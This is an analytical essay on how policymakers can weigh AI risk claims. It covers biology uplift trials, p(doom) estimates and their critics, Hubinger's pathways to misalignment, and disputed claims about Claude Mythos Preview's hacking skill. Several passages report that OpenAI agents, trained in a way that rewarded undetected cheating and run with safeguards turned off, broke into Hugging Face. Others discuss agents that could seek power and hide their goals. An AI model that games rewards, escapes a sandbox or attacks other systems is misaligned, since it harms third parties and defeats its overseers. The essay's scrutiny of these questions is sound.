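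The plans still weren't good enough to work. Graders checked each one for 18 errors, each enough to make the whole procedure fail. Plans from the Mythos Preview group contained 4.3 of these errors on average, and the best plan contained two. Anthropic added that even a perfect plan would be hard for experts to carry out.

Later exercises suggest that models can make up for missing specialist knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI and asked the teams to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease with Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't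 reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

Every team in these exercises had a model, so the results don't measure uplift directly, and five or six teams are too few to support firm conclusions. But the results raise a possibility that the Active Site trial could not test. When Anthropic asked five teams without weapons expertise to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos 5, none produced a plan free of critical gaps. The company concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It restricted access to the model's most advanced biology skills.

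*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the same threshold, but criticised Anthropic for relying on the judgement of so few experts and for not having outsiders check its conclusions. Both criticisms seem right, since Anthropic is using some of its smallest samples to judge the cases nearest the threshold.

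Newer models can also do more of the work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can increasingly run specialised biological design software without step-by-step help, which lets experts test many more designs. Participants in the 2025 trial mostly used models as advisers, so repeating it with novices would miss much of this change. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be considerably harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer supervision.

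### Real attackers

Trial participants differ from attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The Active Site volunteers had a free, fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to hide what they were doing. They also worked with a virus that is simpler to make than influenza. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and put more effort into learning to use the models. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, even though a model can often help diagnose a problem from a photograph. METR's author says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

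There is now some evidence about real users. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. If he is right, at least some of the people seeking this help are government-backed professionals, and a trial of undergraduates provides very little evidence of how much a model helps such professionals.

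These cases make it harder to dismiss the danger as hypothetical, but they can't replace trials. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the misuse it describes. But a real case has no comparison group, so investigators have to guess what the same people would have managed without the model. If the company blocks them early, nobody finds out whether their plan would have worked.

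## Probabilities of catastrophe as grounds for policy

A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The estimate covers every route to catastrophe, often with no end date, and people differ in which catastrophe they mean. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei's figure of 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

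These numbers reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes Hubinger's post: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments when calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*.

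### Why people want a number

With a probability of catastrophe, policymakers can calculate expected value instead of reasoning only from the worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. If that chance is 1%, the rule prevents $100 billion of harm on average, well above its cost, but if it is 0.01%, the rule prevents only $1 billion and isn't worth the money.

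This doesn't help people who count extinction as the loss of everyone who might otherwise have lived, because even a tiny probability of extinction then outweighs any drawback of a policy to prevent it.

### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI at all. They think nobody can justify these estimates in any of the three ways that might persuade a sceptic. They made the argument in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and reissued it in October 2026. In a new preface, they add that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone and that forecasting is valuable in general. Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI.

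One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers. For AI, people have looked for comparable cases in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps answer the main questions of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

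Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to use a tested model of the process that would cause it. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur, even though nobody has seen one end civilisation. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and there is no comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't address whether people could control it.

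Estimates therefore rest on judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and it published the results in 2023. Over several months, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

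### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor think we shouldn't trust forecasts of extinction because of a forecaster's track record, as we often do with other predictions that the forecaster can't fully explain. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who makes the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling the two apart by their scores could take around a hundred million forecasts.

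This number depends on how you run the test. In the example, the two people forecast different events, most of which are not rare. If you ask someone about 1,000 unrelated rare events and they give each a 1% chance, about ten should happen. If none does, 1% was almost certainly too high. A test like this can identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but someone who judges rare industrial accidents well might still be wrong about AI.

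The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts had given it 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk.

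This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does want to use the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. It also supports their larger point, since the records don't show whose extinction estimate to believe. The records also show that forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the prediction platform Metaculus, makes this point as part of its defence of forecasting.

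### Justifying the costs to citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is political. A government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it shouldn't impose such limits on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans developers from publishing a model's weights, some companies and researchers lose a great deal. A forecaster's 10% estimate of catastrophe is a poor explanation to give them, especially if the forecaster can't explain the number.

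This argument is partly persuasive, but people who would be harmed by a dangerous model are owed reasons too. They never agreed to the risk, and the lack of a reliable estimate would be a poor explanation for exposing them to it.

Refusing to estimate also doesn't remove the need to decide. A legislator who votes down a safety rule because the probabilities are unreliable has still acted as if the risk were too small to justify it. One reader of the essay made a related objection, that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is itself a probability judgement, based on no past frequencies or tested model.

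They recommend that governments choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader sensibly added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

A rough range of probabilities can be enough to decide on a policy, as with the choice between a filter and a ban. The $10 billion rule above is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is over 0.1%. Both of the tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, are higher, so a legislator who trusted either group would vote for the rule. Suppose instead that a long pause in AI development would cost $5 trillion and halve the risk. It is worth its cost only if the chance of disaster is over 10%, which is below Hubinger's figure but above both medians. Unreliable estimates can therefore be enough to justify a cheap measure, but whether an expensive one is justified may depend entirely on whose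 estimate is used.

### What newer surveys have found

The answers also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a close variant of this question, and their median was about 50%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Wording matters even for less dramatic questions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median dates for two similar-sounding milestones in automating human work differed by more than 69 years.

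Advocates can pick the findings about expert opinion that suit them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its proposal partly with a finding that 38% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI surpasses people at every task. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial published in the Korea Times, emphasizes that experts have reached no consensus that extinction is likely. Both descriptions are fair, since a large minority of the field is very worried.

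The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel handles one problem better than a bare p(doom) does, because it asks for separate estimates under different conditions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

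| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are still judgements, but they help set priorities. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this large to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. A government could reasonably prepare more as it sees signs that the rapid scenario is coming true.

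Other experts sound far more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a loss of over $100 billion could count as catastrophic in that study, and the list included slow harms such as inequality. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The forecasting panel's answers imply only about a 16% chance that an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2031. The two studies asked different questions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

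When the 272 experts also considered a world with practical safety measures, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. That comparison is more useful to a legislator than either figure alone, because a law is worth passing only if it changes the outcome. An ordinary p(doom) already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do, so it can't show how much a new law would help. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

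### Where Hubinger's figure comes from

Hubinger's estimate is high even compared with the expert panel's. He put the chance of everyone dying within a decade at more than 10%, while the panel's median estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050 was 5%, even assuming rapid progress.

His post didn't include a derivation, but an essay he wrote in late 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, shows some of the thinking behind his concern. It lists three ways in which training could produce a misaligned model, with the chance he had given each in early 2024 of becoming a catastrophic problem:

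- Pre-training could produce a misaligned model by itself (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could bring out a misaligned "persona", one of the characters that the model has learned to imitate (10–15%).
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could produce an agent that seeks power and hides its goals (20–25%).

By the time of the essay, Hubinger had lowered the estimate for pre-training to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had remained predictors even as they grew much larger. If the three problems are independent, his numbers imply a roughly 29% to 39% chance that at least one becomes catastrophic.

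A catastrophic alignment problem would cause extinction within a decade only if somebody built a superintelligence in that time and the failure killed everyone instead of doing some lesser harm. If the chance of a catastrophic alignment problem is 35% and the two further steps have chances of 60% and 50%, the chance of extinction is about 10%. If the further steps each have a chance of 30%, it is about 3%. Hubinger may not have reached his figure this way, but anyone who wants to check it needs his numbers for steps like these.

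### What would change it

Hubinger's revision on pre-training shows that evidence can change his mind. Training on long real-world tasks worried him most, and he said that developers had not yet done much of it. Researchers can try it on a small scale. His largest estimate should fall if models trained to run simulated businesses for months repeatedly showed no sign of hidden goals, even when examined with interpretability tools, and rise if the models began to hoard resources and deceive their overseers.

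Good behaviour from today's models would change his view much less, because he already considers most of them "pretty well aligned". He is worried about systems too clever for people to check. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, reacted differently to recent progress. Transformer reports that he cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in early 2026, and finds current models more aligned than he had expected. The two disagree about how much we can learn from present models about superhuman ones, and that may be impossible to settle before superhuman models exist.

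Hubinger's worry also depends on AI learning to improve itself at an accelerating rate, which the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts is near. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own machinery, but argues that self-improvement that keeps itself going without human direction is a radically different achievement. Developers could publish evidence on this, such as how much of their research AI does unaided and whether this is speeding up progress.

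Some forecasts can be tested sooner. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, a researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. If none exists by November 2027, that will be only slight evidence against his forecast, since he thought that outcome more likely. It will be even weaker evidence if the companies do slow down.

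### What a legislator can do with it

Axios points out that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while the public hears it as a safety alarm. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Unlike an airline's crash rate, which is based on millions of flights, Hubinger's figure is his judgement about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

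Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes the researcher as saying that "the risk from present models is low". His estimate is therefore a weak reason to restrict today's chatbots and a better one to look closely at attempts to automate AI research.

The most useful part of Hubinger's post for a legislator may be his statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. A parliamentary committee can ask the company what it has instead, and have outside experts examine the answer, without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

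### Looking at the pathways instead

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal goes further, arguing that policymakers should set p(doom) aside and examine how particular catastrophes would happen. It was written by two longtime critics of environmental alarmism, who found in those debates that new risks usually resemble old ones and that remedies are more readily available than either side admits. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and a government would want to prevent it.

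Their account of the Hugging Face break-in shows the strength of this approach. OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. The company then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, turned off its standard safeguards and kept them in a poorly secured sandbox. A developer can fix each of these problems, and a regulator can ask about them, but debating whether the chance of doom is 2% or 20% would not have uncovered any of them.

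The essay is less convincing when it calls misalignment incoherent because people disagree about what AI should do. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company, and we can call that a failure without agreeing on all human values.

Collman and colleagues' objection to safety plans that only list foreseen dangers applies here too. The objection matters more for Hubinger's scenario than for a cyberattack or a pandemic, because he fears a system that could find routes its makers had missed. Even so, his essay is partly a list of pathways, and the estimate he revised was for a pathway on which evidence had come in.

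## How hype and alarm use claims that cannot be checked

When people who build AI warn that it could kill everyone, as Evan Hubinger did, the public has to judge the warning without seeing what the builders have seen. Some people conclude that the danger must be enormous, while others conclude that the warning is advertising.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports, whether or not the speaker is sincere. The term comes from the study of foreign policy. Critics of the 2003 Iraq war applied it to the American government's claims about Iraqi weapons, which rested on intelligence that the public could not examine.

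### Why exaggeration is easy

A roofer who tells you that your roof is about to collapse stands to profit from the repair, but you can check the claim by looking in the attic or asking another roofer. You can't check claims about an unreleased AI model this way, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and decides who else may see it.

Claims about AI dangers are also hard to refute, because tests can rarely rule a danger out. Predictions without a date are even harder to refute, because waiting never proves them wrong.

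The most dramatic version of a claim gets the most attention, which can make a threat seem larger than it is even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose a hundred analysts honestly estimate the damage from some kind of attack. The true figure is $10 billion, and their errors have a standard deviation of $3 billion. The highest estimate will typically be about $17.5 billion. If journalists report only that estimate, the public hears a figure 75% too high.

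Speakers usually lose little by being wrong. If the disaster they predicted doesn't happen, they can say that their warning helped prevent it or that the disaster is still coming. A company that plays down a danger has some of the same protection, because outsiders can't check its reassurances either.

People who argue about threat inflation often confuse four different things:

- A false claim is wrong, whatever the speaker believed.
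- An oversold claim has a true core. Someone might show that a model can attack one badly defended network and then say that no network is safe.
- A sincere warning can also serve the speaker. A researcher who is truly afraid of AI may also become famous for saying so.
- In deliberate marketing, the speaker picks a claim for its effect on customers, investors or legislators. The claim may still be true.

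You can check whether a claim is false or oversold without knowing anything about the speaker, but to tell whether a warning is sincere or calculated, you would need to know what the speaker was thinking. Debates about AI often turn to motives anyway, probably because most people can't inspect a model but can still speculate about why someone spoke.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware attacks

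Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" gangs. The paper's summary contains the stronger claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked in a cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

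Siegel and colleagues got this number by labelling eight gangs as AI-enabled and counting all their attacks, including 815 by a gang called LockBit. They did not look for signs of AI in each attack. If a gang had once used a chatbot to polish an email, this method would count all its attacks as AI attacks.

The paper's total of 2,811 is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks in its table of ten ransomware gangs that it calls AI-associated. The total therefore seems to leave out every other gang. If it does, the 80% is the share of those attacks carried out by eight of the ten supposedly AI-using gangs, and it is not evidence about ransomware in general.

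The evidence for the labels was thin too. The paper counts 314 attacks from 2024 by a gang called Akira, but the web page it cites predicts that the gang would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. The paper also cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025) points out that none of them mention AI.

Few readers seem to have checked the figure. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) repeated it to security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* and assured them that it "isn't theoretical". Researchers who track ransomware gangs began to criticise the paper more than six months after it became public. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes one of them, Kevin Beaumont, who called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said the description of the gangs was untrue. MIT Sloan took the paper down and, according to Techzine, announced that a revised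 version was coming.

Michael Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that criminals are using AI more, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare. Those claims are reasonable, but they would not have made headlines. People can attract attention with a striking claim and fall back on a modest version when critics object.

Safe Security stood to gain if companies became more afraid of AI attacks, and that alone gave readers a good reason to check the number. But the paper failed because its method could not support its conclusion, and it would have failed in the same way if four disinterested professors had written it. Nothing public shows whether the authors believed their figure.

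Critics could check this paper easily because many independent researchers watch ransomware gangs and could compare its claims with what they had seen. Critics have much less evidence to work with when a claim is about a model that only its maker and some chosen partners can use.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. The company gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before similar models became widely available.

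Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the technical claims in a long post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They said the model could find *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to do something the software should not allow. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one in the morning.

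Carlini and colleagues also said that they had found thousands of serious flaws, but they could describe hardly any of them because over 99% had not yet been fixed. Security researchers have long withheld details of unfixed flaws, with good reason, because publishing them would help attackers. But outsiders therefore had to take the most dramatic number in the announcement on trust, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify.

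They offered two partial remedies. One was a set of *hashes*, short codes computed from documents describing some of the hidden flaws and exploits. Changing a single letter of a document changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so those for flaws it had reported by 7 April were due by about 20 August. The hashes prevent the company from inventing or improving a finding afterwards. But Anthropic chose which documents to hash, so the hashes can't show whether those findings were typical.

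The other remedy was human review. Outside contractors read 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were as accurate, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. Their estimate depends on that assumption, but the 198 reports were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent contractors the flaws it already considered most severe.

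The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the announcement a "highlight reel" in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They wanted to know how often the model had reported flaws that didn't exist. If a model reports 1,000 flaws and 900 are real, a small team can fix them. If only 50 are real, skilled people will spend most of their time on false reports, and so will an attacker. Schneier and Lie took Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness and did not accuse it of bad faith. But they objected that a private company had made the decision on evidence nobody else could evaluate, and they called for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall results.

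### Could small models do the same?

There would be little point in restricting access to Mythos Preview if cheap public models could already find these flaws. AISLE, a company that sells an AI tool for finding software flaws, tested this with two of Anthropic's published examples. All eight models it tried recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully recovered a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

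Many sceptics cited the result as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. But AISLE had given the models the relevant pieces of code and some hints. For the OpenBSD flaw, it told them to consider what happens when a certain kind of number gets too large and wraps around, which is a central part of the flaw. Anthropic, by contrast, had given Mythos Preview a whole program and asked it to find a security problem.

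Another company, Semgrep, then ran a test without the hints. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when the researchers pointed them to the exact function.

AISLE's experiment still has value despite the hints. Software can split a large program into small pieces and feed them to a cheap model one at a time, which partly replaces the hints. AISLE later built such a system and rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with inexpensive models, but it did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way. Its work is good evidence that people had underestimated what small models can do with the right software around them, but it is poor evidence that Mythos Preview was nothing new, especially since AISLE didn't ask the small models to build working exploits.

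### Which claims held up

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

Benchmark results supported the claim about exploits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, Mythos Preview reached the most severe level of attack on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

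This also explains why some people thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had relied on benchmarks that both models nearly completed, so the scores couldn't show which model was better.

It was less clear that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of the model. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, and nobody has published a comparison with equal spending.

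Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a well-known and widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers had already scanned their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools and called the launch a marketing stunt. AISLE says its own system later found six flaws that Mythos Preview had missed. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find, but a model far better than its predecessors should arguably have found those six.

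Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage at finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That partly answers Schneier and Lie, who asked for the false alarm rate, but the rate itself would still be more useful than the impressions of Anthropic's partners.

Anthropic bundled a true claim about exploits with a weaker one about discovery. Many critics made the opposite mistake and treated doubts about discovery as if they refuted both claims. Whether the model was too dangerous to release also depends on how quickly defenders can repair their software. Epoch AI expected that wide release would force defenders to make repairs much faster or suffer more successful attacks. The launch may also have been excellent publicity, but that doesn't show that Anthropic's claims were false.

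### What Coxon revealed and what he left out

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 drew over 150 million views in two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that the post spread further than earlier warnings partly because the break-in at Hugging Face had just given people a concrete example of AI agents out of control.

Coxon anticipated the charge of hype and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he added that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express their fear in private. Outsiders can't check what people said in private, but Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, which confirmed that Coxon was not the only one at Anthropic who felt this way. Their agreement is good evidence about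 what researchers believe but much weaker evidence about what AI will do, because they may share mistaken assumptions.

Forlini complains that Coxon gave nobody anything to act on. Coxon named no project that a regulator could stop, cited no occasion on which managers had ignored a danger, and published no documents. A government can investigate an accusation that a company skipped a particular test in March, but not a general accusation that it is gambling with people's lives.

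In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon was more specific and much less dramatic. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would start cutting corners under pressure. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the post that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, unless he considers taking part in the race irresponsible in itself. He seems to, but most people who saw the post will have missed the distinction.

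There is fairly good evidence that Coxon was sincere. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but a warning that AI could kill everyone seems unlikely to raise their price. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, points out that critics of AI companies can build careers on podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

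### Amodei's warning and the charge of regulatory capture

A few days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that two developments persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI across the industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also disclosed similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic.

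Anthropic's only promise that did not depend on its competitors was to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they found. The slowdown depended on other companies and on the American government, which would have to suspend competition law so that rivals could agree on limits.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked, because they were the frontier. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. In it, he accused them of wanting a cartel and said they had selfish reasons for caution, since a cyberattack with one of their models could expose them to enormous lawsuits. If they didn't slow down on their own, he wrote, people would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture".

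Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, after Anthropic supported a California transparency law. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* still argues that strict rules will crush small companies, because only rich ones can afford to comply. It also objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example, is partly funded by a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

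Ian Bremmer, a political analyst who writes for GZERO Media, takes a position between Sacks and Amodei. He thinks the risks are real but the rhetoric is exaggerated, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unconsciously. In his view, talk of all-powerful models builds excitement before a company sells shares to the public. A slower pace would also suit companies that are struggling to finance and build enough data centres.

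### Do the warnings pay?

Big Technology answers that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. The warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which threaten the growth the companies need to justify their valuations.

The financial risk was real when Amodei spoke, because Anthropic was preparing what might have been the largest share sale in history. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that its bankers might have to lower the price or postpone the sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not list in 2026 because the safety debate made it a bad moment, although OpenAI had already signalled that it probably wouldn't be ready.

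Anthropic went public on 19 November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning its six-week training delay made the news. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay. The episode is evidence against the idea that warnings are always ruinous, but it doesn't show that they are profitable.

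The charge of capture is hard to test for a different reason. A company that wanted a cartel would ask for permission to coordinate with its rivals, and so would a company that sincerely feared a race it couldn't stop alone. The details of a proposal are better evidence of the company's motive than the request itself. A legislator can check whether the rules bind Anthropic as tightly as they bind its competitors, whether small developers are exempt, and whether the evaluators depend on the companies for money or jobs.

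Sacks's challenge to slow down first was a fair test of sincerity, and the six-week delay partly meets it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The blog's author still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic had also reported a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, the legal document for people buying its shares. The claim is more credible there than in an essay because a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits.

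The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist and serves a president who wants to beat China in AI. He conceded in his post that he doesn't see what the companies see in their laboratories, so he has even less evidence for his claim about their motives than they have for their claims about the danger.

Knowing Amodei's motives would do little to settle whether his claims are true. Even if leaked emails proved that he had timed his essay to help the share sale, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. His forecast about the internet could still be wrong even if he gave away every share he owned.

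### What alarm does to its audience

Bremmer would rather people warn about biological weapons and cyberattacks than about the apocalypse. This advice reflects a common worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening.

In three online experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

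This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But parliaments have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited space, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there even if it doesn't in people's minds. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show what happens after years of warnings, when people may become more frightened or stop listening.

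Headlines alone were enough to raise concern, even though they contain almost no evidence. An inflated warning may therefore worry the public about as much as an accurate one, which leaves journalists, officials and legislators to check the claims.

### Questions for anyone making an alarming claim

A policymaker who can't inspect a model can still learn a lot by asking the right things:

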